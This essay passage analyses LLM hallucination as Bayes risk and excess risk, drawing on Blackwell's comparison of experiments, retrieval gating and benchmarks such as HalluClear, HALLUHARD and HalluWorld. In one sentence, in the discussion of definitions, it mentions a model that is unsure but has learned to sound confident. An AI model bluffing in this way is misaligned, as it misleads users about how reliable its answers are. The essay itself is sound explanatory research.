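*Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of hallucination on this effect. It assumes that a hidden variable, such as the category an answer belongs to, divides the possible outputs into groups, each with its own distribution. An output "δ-hallucinates" if its probability (or probability density, for continuous outputs) is at most δ in every group. The paper proves that, for infinitely many distributions, the output with the smallest expected squared error, which is always the mean, δ-hallucinates. The proof constructs bell curves whose overall mean falls where each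 curve is low. Under further assumptions about how the group means vary, the paper also derives a lower bound on the probability that the mean δ-hallucinates.

They describe the result as showing that even Bayes-optimal estimators hallucinate. This is consistent with the formula above because their estimator is optimal for squared error, and their definition of hallucination is also different. If each possible founding year forms its own group, 1910 has a probability of zero in both groups, so it δ-hallucinates for every δ. The answer 1900 has a probability of 1 in one of the groups, so it doesn't δ-hallucinate, although it is wrong half the time. Under this definition, an answer that is plausible on some account of the facts is not a hallucination, even if it is false.

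Liu, Hu and colleagues extend the theorem to cross-entropy, the loss that language models are usually trained to minimize. In that version, the output is the whole list of predicted probabilities, but users see only the text generated from them. In the founding-year example, a model that minimized cross-entropy perfectly would give 1900 and 1920 a probability of one half each. It would never output 1910, and sampling from it would have a risk of 0.5, the Bayes risk.

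The experiments that Liu, Hu and colleagues ran with language models add little. They trained two small Qwen models further on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each, then measured how closely the models' answers resembled common wrong answers in TruthfulQA. For the larger model, the score rose from 0.187 to between 0.210 and 0.217. But the score measures overlap in wording, and a true answer can share most of its words with a false one. As a remedy, they suggest training models to commit to one probable answer instead of averaging several, which is close to the best strategy under 0-1 loss.

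Averaging can also go wrong when the answers aren't numbers. Suppose the user wants the full list of subcommittee members, and the loss counts every name wrongly included or left out. Tomov and colleagues show that the best list under this loss contains each item whose probability is at least one half, which here is only Dan. The list "Dan" has an expected 1.25 mistakes, compared with 1.45 for "Ada and Dan", but Dan is not the only member in any of the three possible cases. Under 0-1 loss the best list is "Ada and Dan", which is exactly right with probability 0.40.

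A loss that gives credit for near misses can still be useful for long answers, where two replies rarely match word for word. In *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk* (2026), Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues at Meta collected 16 replies to each query, from four models at four levels of randomness. Their method selects the reply most similar on average to the others in meaning and wording. Because it has to choose an existing reply, it can return a compromise such as 1910 only if a model has already produced it.

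The method relies on models making different mistakes while agreeing on the truth. Fang and colleagues calculate that if each reply is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least 70% of the 16 replies are wrong is about 1 in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.5 between replies from the same model, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. But this assumes the four models are independent of one another, so the estimate is too low if they learned the same misconception from the same web pages.

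### What the probability means when the fact is settled

Ben either chairs the committee or doesn't, so it is fair to ask what his probability of 0.3 refers to. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives a well-known example of this puzzle. A few days after American troops killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, President Obama told an interviewer that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there, even though he either was or wasn't.

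On the subjective reading, a probability is a particular person's degree of belief, given the information that person has. It can apply to a single event that has already happened. This reading suits the committee example well, and the proof needs no change.

The Bayes risk depends on whose probabilities are used, and people with the same information can hold different beliefs. Someone who assigns 0.3 to Ada, 0.6 to Ben and 0.1 to Cleo would answer "Ben" and put the smallest possible risk at 0.4. Someone who is wrongly certain that Ada is the chair would calculate a Bayes risk of zero and give the wrong answer every time. With a language model, it isn't obvious whose probabilities to use.

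The case against random answers depends on having a posterior. An answerer with no prior probabilities can instead look for a rule that does tolerably well whatever the facts are. Suzuki and colleagues take this approach by studying the worst case over all possible ground truths, and randomizing then becomes worthwhile. Any particular name has a worst-case risk of 1, because someone else may be the chair, whereas choosing one of the three names at random has a risk of two thirds whoever the chair is. Icard similarly accepts that an agent should randomize if it has no time to work out sensible probabilities and a random choice is the best option it has found.

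The other common reading treats probabilities as frequencies. Queries come from a population, each with its own facts and information, and α(y) is the share of cases with the same q and I in which y is admissible. Tests of language models measure similar frequencies. For example, Kalai and colleagues define the error of a classifier that separates valid responses from errors, where the correct labels are fixed and only the choice of example is random. Gumaan derives a guarantee that also concerns frequencies. It says that a model that rarely hallucinates on its training data and is not too complex will probably have a low hallucination risk on new data. The guarantee applies to queries as a group and doesn't give the risk for any one of them.

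The frequency reading has a problem if we take "the same q and I" literally. If the facts don't change, the committee question has the same right answer every time anyone asks it, so the share is always 0 or 1. A table of the right answers to every question in a test would have zero risk, so the smallest risk over all rules would be zero whatever an answerer could know. To get useful frequencies, we have to group different cases, as we group abalone with seven rings, so that the right answer varies within the group.

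But any question belongs to many groups. Suppose the person listed first is the chair in 30% of village committees and in 70% of committees that list their members by seniority. A village committee that lists its members by seniority belongs to both groups, and neither group contains the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) calls this the reference class problem and quotes Dawid's remark that a risk computed from groups "will depend on the choice of background variables". We could use only committees that belong to both groups, but there are fewer of those, and if we keep adding details we end up with a single committee again.

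One possible solution would rely on counting how often Ben becomes chair in many imagined reruns of the world's history, which nobody could observe. Dawid finds this kind of idea "closer to science fiction than to real science".

Dawid also considers the opposite direction, starting with probabilities for individual cases and asking what they imply about frequencies in groups. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about 30% of them. Dawid concludes that this approach seems to give essentially unique values for individual risks, but those values are relative to a specified body of information, and typically nobody can compute them. In the committee example we avoided this problem by stating the posterior. No one can write down the posterior for a real chatbot, whose information includes all its trained weights.

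## How the minimum risk depends on information

In the committee example, 0.50 is the minimum risk given the answerer's original information. Suppose the answerer now finds a document that names the true chair with probability 0.8 and each of the other two people with probability 0.1. Multiplying these figures by the three people's original probabilities of being chair (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) gives the probability of each combination of true chair and person named.

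| True chair | Document names Ada | Document names Ben | Document names Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Cleo | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

If the document names Ada, she is the chair with probability 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, so the answer "Ada" has a risk of about 0.11. If it names Ben or Cleo, repeating that name has a risk of about 0.23 or 0.33, respectively. No other answer has a lower risk in any of these cases. An answerer who always repeats the document's name is wrong only when the document is wrong, so the Bayes risk is 0.20.

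The document doesn't always help. Without it, the answerer would say "Ada". With probability 0.10, Ada is the chair but the document names someone else, so a right answer becomes wrong. With probability 0.40, the document correctly names Ben or Cleo, so a wrong answer becomes right. The risk therefore falls by 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.20.

### Why more information can't raise the minimum

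Let J be the extra information, here the document. Before J arrives, the posterior admissibility of an answer y is the average of the values it could have afterwards:

P(y ∈ A(F, q) | q, I) = E[P(y ∈ A(F, q) | q, I, J) | q, I].

For any particular J, the answer y can't have a higher posterior admissibility than the best answer for that J. So the right-hand side is at most

E[max_z P(z ∈ A(F, q) | q, I, J) | q, I].

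This holds for every y, including the best answer given I alone, so the average of the maximum is at least the maximum of the average. Averaging over queries and subtracting from 1 shows that the Bayes risk with I and J is no higher than with I alone.

The table shows the same inequality in numbers. An answerer without the document must choose one row, and the largest row total is 0.50. An answerer with the document can choose a different row in each column, and the largest entries in the three columns add up to 0.80.

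The two risks are equal only if a single answer is best whatever J turns out to be. Extra information lowers the minimum only if it could change the best answer.

A quicker argument is that anyone who receives extra information can ignore it. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, builds a general proof on this idea. Any strategy possible with a noisy observation is also possible with the clean one, because the answerer could add the noise first. The argument still works if an outside requirement, such as fairness between groups, restricts which strategies are acceptable. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computation to future work, although they matter for language models, which can use extra text badly.

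### Comparing one source with another

In statistics, an experiment is anything that produces observations whose probabilities depend on the unknown facts. The committee document is an experiment in this sense. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if it allows at least as good a result in every decision problem, whatever the possible actions and losses. The definition comes from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

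Blackwell proved that one experiment is more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second's results by adding noise to the first's. Suppose a clerk copies the committee document, but half the time ignores it and writes one of the three names at random. The copy is right about 57% of the time, and the Bayes risk for someone who has only the copy is about 0.43. The original is at least as useful as the copy for every question about the committee, because anyone with the original could make such a copy. Blackwell's proof uses a more general form of the inequality above, with any convex function in place of the maximum.

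The converse is that if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, the second is equivalent to a noisy copy of the first. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two possible states of the facts. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the general result and removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) notes that Blackwell credited part of the result to Sherman and Stein, and *On Experiments* (2025) calls it the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem.

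Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. Suppose that instead of finding the document, the answerer emails Ada, who truthfully says whether she is the chair but not who else might be. Which of the two sources gives the smaller minimum risk then depends on the query.

| Query | With the document | With Ada's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chair? | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Is Ada the chair? | 0.15 | 0 |
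| Is Cleo the chair? | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The sources are equally good for the question "Who is the chair?", but Ada's reply is better for a question about Ada and the document is better for one about Cleo. So, by Blackwell's theorem, neither source is a noisy copy of the other. A test that used only the first question would not show this difference.

### A source that carries information but doesn't help

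Now suppose there are only two candidates, Ada with probability 0.9 and Ben with probability 0.1, and a source that names the true chair 80% of the time. If the source names Ada, her probability rises to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. If it names Ben, her probability falls to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. "Ada" is the best answer either way, so the Bayes risk stays at 0.10.

The risk in a particular instance can still change a lot. It falls to about 0.03 when the source names Ada and rises to about 0.31 when it names Ben, which happens 26% of the time. The proof guarantees only that the average risk won't rise, so an answerer who sees the source name Ben can be less certain than before despite having more information.

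A single source can change the best answer only if it is right more than 90% of the time. But two sources that are each right 80% of the time can change it together if their errors are independent. When both name Ben, he is the chair with probability 0.64. The overall Bayes risk with both sources is 0.072. A developer who tested each source separately would wrongly conclude that neither was useful.

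The single source has positive value in information theory even though it never changes the answer. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits as the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the outcome that occurs. The original probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, have an entropy of 0.47 bits. After the source names someone, the average entropy is 0.36 bits. The difference, about 0.1 bits, is the mutual information between the source and the chair.

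Suppose instead that the answerer gives a probability for each candidate and the loss is log₂(1/p), where p is now the probability given to the true chair. The smallest expected value of this log loss is the entropy, and extra information lowers it by exactly the mutual information. *Scaling-Aware Adapter for Structure-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (Jing, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to explain why giving a language model the three-dimensional structure of molecules can reduce hallucination. The theorem alone isn't enough to show this, because log loss can fall while the probability of a wrong answer stays the same, as it does with the weak source. The paper's test on 200 molecules and proteins is better evidence. A model called Mol-Llama had a hallucination rate of 0.12 with structural input, compared with 0.28 for a version that received only the sequence of symbols describing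 each molecule.

Entropy sets both a lower and an upper bound on the smallest achievable error probability. The lower bound is known as Fano's inequality, and Feder and Merhav (1994) derived the best possible upper bound in *Relations between entropy and error probability*. With two possible answers, the smallest error is at most half the remaining entropy, a bound that also appears in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011). For the weak source, the two bounds place the Bayes risk between about 0.07 and 0.18, a wide range that includes the true value of 0.10.

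With more than two answers, entropy can rank situations in the wrong order. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit and a Bayes risk of 0.5. If one answer has a probability of 0.6 and forty others have 0.01 each, the entropy is higher, at about 3.1 bits, but the Bayes risk is lower, at 0.4. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) discuss a stronger version of this problem, in which one source carries at least as much mutual information as another for every possible prior but is still worse for some decision.

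Blackwell's ordering avoids the problem because it requires more than a reduction in entropy. According to QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a more informative source must lower expected uncertainty at least as much as a less informative one under every concave measure of uncertainty. These measures include entropy and the probability that the best answer is wrong.

### The layers of information

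The information available to a chatbot comes from several places, and the smallest achievable risk depends on which of them we count.

Someone who knew all the relevant facts could answer a query with no risk, as long as it had an admissible answer. The training corpus, the text from which a model learns, contains only some of those facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that a corpus is a finite snapshot, while the number of facts about the world keeps growing. The corpus also contains errors, so even someone who could read all of it would sometimes have to guess.

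Training then turns the corpus into weights, which can't contain more information about the facts than the corpus did. They usually contain less because, as *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) notes, a finite number of weights forces lossy compression. The random numbers that training uses add no information about the facts because they have no connection with them. The Bayes risk given only the weights is therefore at least as high as the risk given the whole corpus, by the same argument as for the clerk's copy.

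How much the compression raises the minimum risk depends on what people later ask. Suppose the weights record whether the committee document named Ada, but not whom it named otherwise. The minimum risk stays at 0.15 for the query "Is Ada the chair?" but rises from 0.20 to 0.33 for "Who is the chair?" De Heide (2026) proves in *Statistical reduction before the target is known* that a summary preserves the Bayes risk for every possible later decision only if it is sufficient, which means that the discarded details carry no further information about the facts. In some cases no real compression meets this condition. A developer trains a model before knowing what users will ask, so compression is likely to raise the minimum risk for some questions, though not necessarily the ones users care about.

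Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate separate minimum risks for the corpus and the weights in an artificial setting. There are N questions with K equally likely answers each, and no answer gives a clue to any other. The training data answer M of the questions, and the model can store B bits about those answers. Its error rate is then at least

(M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K),

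where δ(B/M) is the smallest possible error rate on the questions in the training data when the model can store B/M bits for each. The other term is the error from guessing the remaining answers. With 5,000 questions, ten possible answers to each and training data that cover 1,000 of the questions, the minimum changes with the layer as follows.

| Information available | Smallest risk |
|---|---|
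| None | 0.90 |
| Weights that store 640 bits | 0.83 |
| Weights that store 2,560 bits | 0.74 |
| The whole training corpus | 0.72 |
| All the facts | 0 |

The figures for the weights assume that the model uses its storage as well as possible and needs none of it to tell which questions the training data covered. They aren't estimates for real chatbots, because real facts are related and a model can often infer one from another. But the questions and the facts are the same in every row, and only the information differs.

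Besides its weights, the model can draw on the user's prompt, retrieved text and tool results. These can contain facts that were never in the corpus, so the minimum risk given the weights and these sources can be lower than the minimum given the corpus alone. If the user pastes accurate minutes of the committee's last election into the prompt, the risk can fall to zero even if no training document mentioned the committee.

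*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how much the layer matters in practice by testing AI agents with and without web search. It counts a question as solved if any of four attempts is right. On BrowseComp, an older test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% of the questions without tools and 49.4 percentage points more with search. The paper also introduces 335 new questions that depend on facts from the preceding 90 days and avoid widely reported events. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2% on these. The weights are likely to lack such recent and obscure facts, though the scores measure how the models performed, which may fall short of the best possible performance with the same information.

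A phrase such as "the irreducible hallucination rate" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the layer. Jing and colleagues write that structural input "reduces irreducible Bayes risk", which is not a contradiction if the risk is irreducible only for an answerer limited to the original input. In the artificial example above, 0.83, 0.74 and 0.72 are each irreducible for an answerer limited to the information at that layer.

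The layer is a separate choice from the reference world. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when the winner was Jon Fosse. The reference world is the official record, but the model cannot consult it while answering and must rely on its weights. If an evaluator chose the training data as the reference world, as Bang and colleagues do, someone with the whole corpus would have a minimum risk of zero, no matter how many errors the corpus contained.

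Some tests now report the layers separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has one part for knowledge stored in the weights and another for answers with web search, where every model uses the same search engine. Even this doesn't give all the models the same information, because each one generates its own queries and some search more often than others. Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest on the search part, ran fewer searches on average than the other top models. For a system that searches, we can calculate the minimum risk given the pages it found, or given the best possible searches within some limit. The second figure can be much lower if the system searched poorly.

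### Retrieval as a change of information

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up text related to the query and adds it to the prompt. This changes the model's information, I, but not the facts, the query or the admissible set. If the answerer makes the best use of all its information, the retrieved text can't raise the Bayes risk, whatever its quality, and lowers it only if the text could change the best answer. Similarly, *BalanceRAG* (2026) found that in real systems, answers with and without retrieval were about equally close to the correct one on many questions, but the model answered some questions correctly only with retrieval.

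The practical difficulty is deciding how far to trust the retrieved text. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, study this in a simplified model. For a query x, a fixed language model gives each answer y the probability p(y | x). A retriever finds the k stored cases most similar to the query, and r(y | x) is the share of them whose answer is y. The system combines the two as

(1 − λ) p(y | x) + λ r(y | x),

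where the weight λ, which they call the gate, can differ from query to query. At 0 the system uses only the language model, and at 1 it uses only the retrieved cases.

They choose λ to minimize the expected log loss plus a penalty, ζλ(1 − w). The trust weight w is close to 1 when the stored cases are very similar to the query and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. The constant ζ sets the size of the penalty. Let L_p and L_r be the expected log losses of the language model and the retrieved cases. If λ has to be 0 or 1, the best rule is to use the retrieved cases exactly when

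L_r + ζ(1 − w) < L_p.

Retrieval must improve the predictions by more than the penalty for relying on distant cases. If λ can take any value between 0 and 1, a simple numerical search finds the best one.

Biau and Boyer tried the method on 1,797 images of handwritten digits. The answer was the digit, and a simple classifier stood in for the language model. They replaced 30% of the classifier's training labels with random ones but gave the retriever the correct labels. The combined system was right on 95.4% of the test images, compared with 94.4% for retrieval alone and 93.3% for the classifier alone.

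Biau and Boyer call their all-or-nothing rule "Bayes-optimal", but it doesn't reach the Bayes risk in general, because it only chooses between two given sets of probabilities. Even a mixture of the two can't always match the posterior. In the committee example, Ada's probability is 0.5 before the document is read. If all three candidates had started out equally likely, a document naming her would raise her probability to 0.8. The actual posterior is 0.89, higher than either figure, because the earlier evidence and the document both favor her. No mixture of 0.5 and 0.8 can exceed 0.8. Mixing makes more sense in Biau and Boyer's model, where the language model and the retriever both estimate the same probabilities instead of supplying separate evidence.

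Biau and Boyer's rule also minimizes log loss, which can fall while hallucinations increase. They describe a case in which the language model gives the right answer too high a probability. Suppose two answers have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the model gives them 0.97 and 0.03. Switching to accurate retrieved probabilities cuts the expected log loss from about 1.55 to 0.88 bits. But if the system draws its answers at random from its probabilities, the switch raises its risk from about 0.31 to 0.42, because it now gives the less likely answer more often. If it always gives the most probable answer, the risk is 0.30 before and after.

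A further weakness is that w measures only how similar the stored cases are to the query, not whether their answers are right. Last year's committee minutes may match the question "Who chairs the committee?" almost perfectly and still name the wrong person. An answerer who allowed for the possibility that the chair had changed could learn something from the old minutes, but one who treated them as current might do worse than with no minutes at all.

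## Missing information and failure to use it

Eva and Finn each have to name the committee's chair. A document names the true chair 80% of the time. Eva has never seen it, so she gives the most likely name, Ada. Finn has read it but says "Ada" whatever name is in it. Both are wrong half the time. Finn could cut his risk of error to 0.20 by repeating the name in the document, but Eva can't do better without more information.

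An answer rule's excess risk is the amount by which its actual risk exceeds the Bayes risk for its information:

actual risk = Bayes risk + excess risk.

Eva's risk of 0.50 is a Bayes risk of 0.50 plus an excess of 0, and Finn's is a Bayes risk of 0.20 plus an excess of 0.30. For a single query, the excess is the highest posterior admissibility of any answer minus that of the answer given, max_y α(y) − α(a). It can't be negative, because no rule has a risk below the Bayes risk.

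If the standard for an admissible answer stays the same, only new information lowers the Bayes risk. A developer can provide it by adding a search tool or training a larger model that stores more facts. Better use of existing information, such as giving the most probable answer instead of sampling, lowers the excess risk. Liu and colleagues similarly separate methods that change the information a model can access, such as retrieval, from those that improve the model itself. Training can lower both the Bayes risk and the excess risk, because the weights are part of the information I. A model that makes fewer errors after further training may have stored new facts or may be using old ones better.

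Extra text can also make answers worse. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no retrieved text to 66.1% with text that lacked the necessary information. If the questions were comparable, the whole increase is excess risk, because more text can't raise the Bayes risk. Part of the increase probably came from models declining fewer questions when given text.

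### Stored facts that models fail to produce

No one can calculate the Bayes risk given a real chatbot's weights, but in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found an indirect way to tell whether a fact is missing from the weights or is stored there but the model fails to produce it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as "encoded" if more than half the graded responses to either task were right.

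They then asked the model four questions about each fact without showing it the article. Two of the questions reversed the direction, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs. They say a model "knows" a fact only if it usually answers all four correctly.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately and 11–12% when they could first generate intermediate text ("thinking"). Rare facts were the hardest to recall. For the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. The figures for the most-visited fifth were 99.5% and 84.6%. For facts in Wikipedia, much of the error on obscure facts now seems to be excess risk, although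 researchers have often blamed such errors on missing information.

Model size matters more for storing facts than for recalling them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. Thinking mainly helps with recall. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't otherwise produce, compared with 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded.

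The test for encoding probably somewhat overstates how much the weights encode. The article text, typically about 100 words, could narrow down the answer even though Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that were easy to guess. A correct completion therefore shows that the weights and the article text are enough together, but the weights alone might not be.

### Is an unavoidable error a hallucination?

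Eva's wrong answers are unavoidable if she must give a name, and researchers disagree about whether to call such errors hallucinations.

Liu and colleagues do call them hallucinations, because their rule rejects any false claim, even one about facts the model couldn't see. Their main reason is comparability, since the same test works for summaries, open questions and agents that use websites if the verdict depends only on the claims and a stated standard of truth. The rule also suits users, because a false name misleads them whatever the model could have known.

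The opposite view comes from research on agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, judge an action against the best that any agent could do with the same information. Let s be the information state, which consists of the current screen, the user's instruction and the history so far. An action a is a hallucination if

π(a | s) > π(a* | s) and Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ.

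Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent gives to action a given s, and a* is the best action given s. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting as well as the information allows, and δ is a tolerance. When the action is a single answer that earns 1 if it is admissible and 0 otherwise, Q is the posterior admissibility, and the second condition is that the answer's excess risk is greater than δ.

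Their reason is that a screen often doesn't show everything that matters. Two situations may look identical but require different actions. Jin and colleagues call this perceptual aliasing. Someone who could read the page's code, or had seen what happened next, could tell them apart. An agent with only the screenshot can't, so it will sometimes be wrong however well its developers train it. Counting those errors would make it harder to find the ones that training could fix.

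Both definitions have awkward consequences. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, Eva hallucinates half the time even though she makes perfect use of what she knows, so a developer who looked only at how often she hallucinates might try to fix her reasoning. They also describe hallucinations as errors caused by a wrong picture of the world, and exclude cases where a model is unsure but has learned to sound confident. Their formal definition doesn't exclude these cases, because it depends only on the claims in the output, which can be identical whether the model is bluffing or sincerely mistaken.

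The definition in *HalluClear* has stranger results when applied to the committee. Without the document, an answerer who prefers "Cleo" is hallucinating even if Cleo turns out to be the chair, because the information made Ada more likely. A model that samples its answers from the posterior names Cleo 20% of the time but never hallucinates, because it always gives Ada a higher probability, even though its excess risk is 0.12. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, every date is about equally good, so an invented date isn't a hallucination unless the model could have lowered its risk by declining to answer. The birthdays that Kalai and colleagues collected are a standard example of hallucination, so a definition that might exclude them is hard to accept for chatbots.

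The information state also omits the weights. Jin and colleagues list eight types of hallucination, one of which is inventing a fact for lack of general knowledge. If we count the weights as part of the information, as we do here, some of those errors are unavoidable too.

The best possible action is also hard to find. Jin and colleagues admit that they can't calculate it and assume that human experts who see the same screens are a reasonable substitute. An error that the experts also make would then count as unavoidable, even if the screen contained enough information to avoid it. To measure hallucination at scale, they used other models as judges. In 81% of test cases, the most reliable judge, Gemini 3, identified a type of hallucination that the experts had also marked. By its count, training on about 9,000 examples cut one small agent's hallucination rate on a set of error-prone tasks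 from 57.5% to 25.0%. The training didn't add any information to the screen, so by their definition it reduced avoidable error.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as a hallucination if neither the model's stored knowledge nor the documents it was given support the output. It excludes errors of reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3, whereas *HalluClear* includes faulty logic.

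The first two definitions measure different quantities. Liu and colleagues' count corresponds to the actual risk, and Jin and colleagues' roughly to the excess part of that risk. It seems best to keep the word "hallucination" for every inadmissible answer, as the definition a ∉ A(F, q) does, because anyone with the facts can check whether an answer is false, but checking whether it was avoidable requires a posterior, which we rarely have.

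### Tests in worlds with a known state

Excess risk is easier to recognize when researchers control both the truth and what the model sees. *HalluWorld*, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, allows this. It contains 839 questions about gridworlds, 350 about chess and 529 about logs of software work in a terminal. For the terminal questions, the facts come from snapshots of the file system.

The five types of question differ in whether the text shown to the model contains enough information for a definite answer. The last two columns give GPT-5.5's error rates with thinking enabled.

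| Type | What the model must do | Enough information for a definite answer? | Gridworlds | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Read something in the current view | Yes | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Memory | Track something across earlier views | Yes | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Causal | Work out causes, or what an action would do | Yes, if the model knows the rules | 25.3% | 0.9% |
| Compound | Combine several parts of the record | Yes | 2.7% | 1.9% |
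| Uncertainty | Notice when the evidence is too thin | Often not, and then "can't determine" is right | 0.1% | 23.1% |

For perceptual, memory and compound questions, the Bayes risk should be close to zero, so nearly all the errors are excess risk. The causal questions are less clear because they involve spreading fire, rising water and pressure plates, and a model that doesn't know how these work is missing information. But at least some of the errors on these questions are excess risk too. On a level where models had to predict which squares would be flooded, OpenAI's o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 made no errors, which suggests that the text contained enough information to answer correctly.

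On one causal level, Opus 4.6 was wrong 28.4% of the time without a notice-board and 42.0% of the time with an accurate one. An accurate notice can't raise the Bayes risk, so if the two versions were otherwise the same, the excess over that risk must have risen by at least 13.6 percentage points.

The format of the text can also matter. Liu and colleagues presented the same gridworlds as lists of objects and as maps drawn in text characters. GPT-4o's error rate was 6.8% with lists and 13.6% with maps. Most of this difference is probably excess risk, but on one level that involved rotation, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero with the map. When every model fails, that is a reason to check whether the map contains the information needed to answer the question.

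The terminal results for uncertainty questions are the most worrying for practical use. GPT-5.5 and o3 both gave an unjustified answer to 23.1% of them, Opus 4.6 to 39.4% and Kimi K2.6 to 73.1%. In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 almost never made this mistake. A terminal log can run to 60,000 characters, so it may often contain something that looks like an answer. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 reached its best accuracy on these questions, 84.3%, at high effort, but did worse at low, medium or very high effort than with no reasoning.

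These errors are avoidable if "can't determine" is an allowed answer, because a careful reader can see that the log doesn't settle the question. The other terminal figures need more caution. Liu and colleagues cut text from the middle of the longest logs, which may have removed the evidence for some answers. They also used GPT-5.4 both to write the questions and to judge whether the logs were enough to answer them.

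### What remains after a web search

A model can use web search to find facts that its weights lack, but it may misread what it finds. Fan and colleagues measured these two effects together with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions after each one. Except on programming questions, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then read the full text of the sources, when available, and marked a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or didn't support the claim.

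Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest error rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% for the same model without search. Search also lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 with thinking, from 53.8% to 38.2%. It didn't help Opus 4.5 on programming, where the error rate was 25.7% without search and 29.0% with it, though a difference this small may be noise. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

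Search was much better at preventing false references than unsupported details. The table gives the failure rates for questions about research papers.

| Model | Wrong reference | Reference doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Careless reading doesn't explain everything in the last column, because many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that had read only an abstract lacked the details that it went on to invent. The remaining 30% therefore mixes missing information with failure to use it, and the benchmark doesn't separate them. The 30% also includes mistakes by the judge, which agreed with human annotators on about 88% of decisions about whether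 a source supported a claim.

To distinguish missing information from a failure to use it, someone has to label whether the retrieved text was sufficient. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* treats sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages, regardless of which model reads them. The passages are sufficient if they contain everything needed to derive a complete answer, including any intermediate steps. Retrieved passages are often insufficient because a typical search returns its closest matches even when none of them contains the answer.

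An error made with sufficient passages is excess risk. An error made with insufficient passages is harder to classify because the missing fact may be stored in the model's weights. Private documents are a simpler case because the weights are unlikely to help. In an example from Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations*, a buyer reports a defect by signed letter 15 working days after discovering it. The contract allows ten, but the search finds only the clause that requires written notice, not the one that sets the deadline. A model that relies on the retrieved clause answers that the notice is in time. If the model must answer yes or no, it may be unable to avoid the risk of error. But it can detect that no retrieved passage sets a deadline, so it could answer that the documents don't settle the question.

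Parcalabescu and colleagues at the AI company Aleph Alpha train models to decline when a document lacks the evidence for an answer. They hide each sentence of a document in turn and measure how far the model's probability for the correct answer falls. They use the results to make two versions of the document, one that keeps the most important sentences and one that leaves them out. The model learns to answer from the first and to decline when given the second. On five question-answering tests, wrong answers given without sufficient evidence fell by up to 35 percentage points compared with a model that had only received instructions. Ordinary training on the same data accounted for part of this drop, and the new method did 18 to 20 points better than ordinary training. The decisive evidence was absent throughout, so the gain came from better use of the remaining information.

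Models are not very reliable at labelling whether a text has enough information to answer a question. According to *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), the fact that a model answered doesn't reliably show that the text was sufficient, since models often produce plausible answers from inadequate text. A model asked what is missing may instead name gaps that don't exist.

### Answers that the prompt already determines

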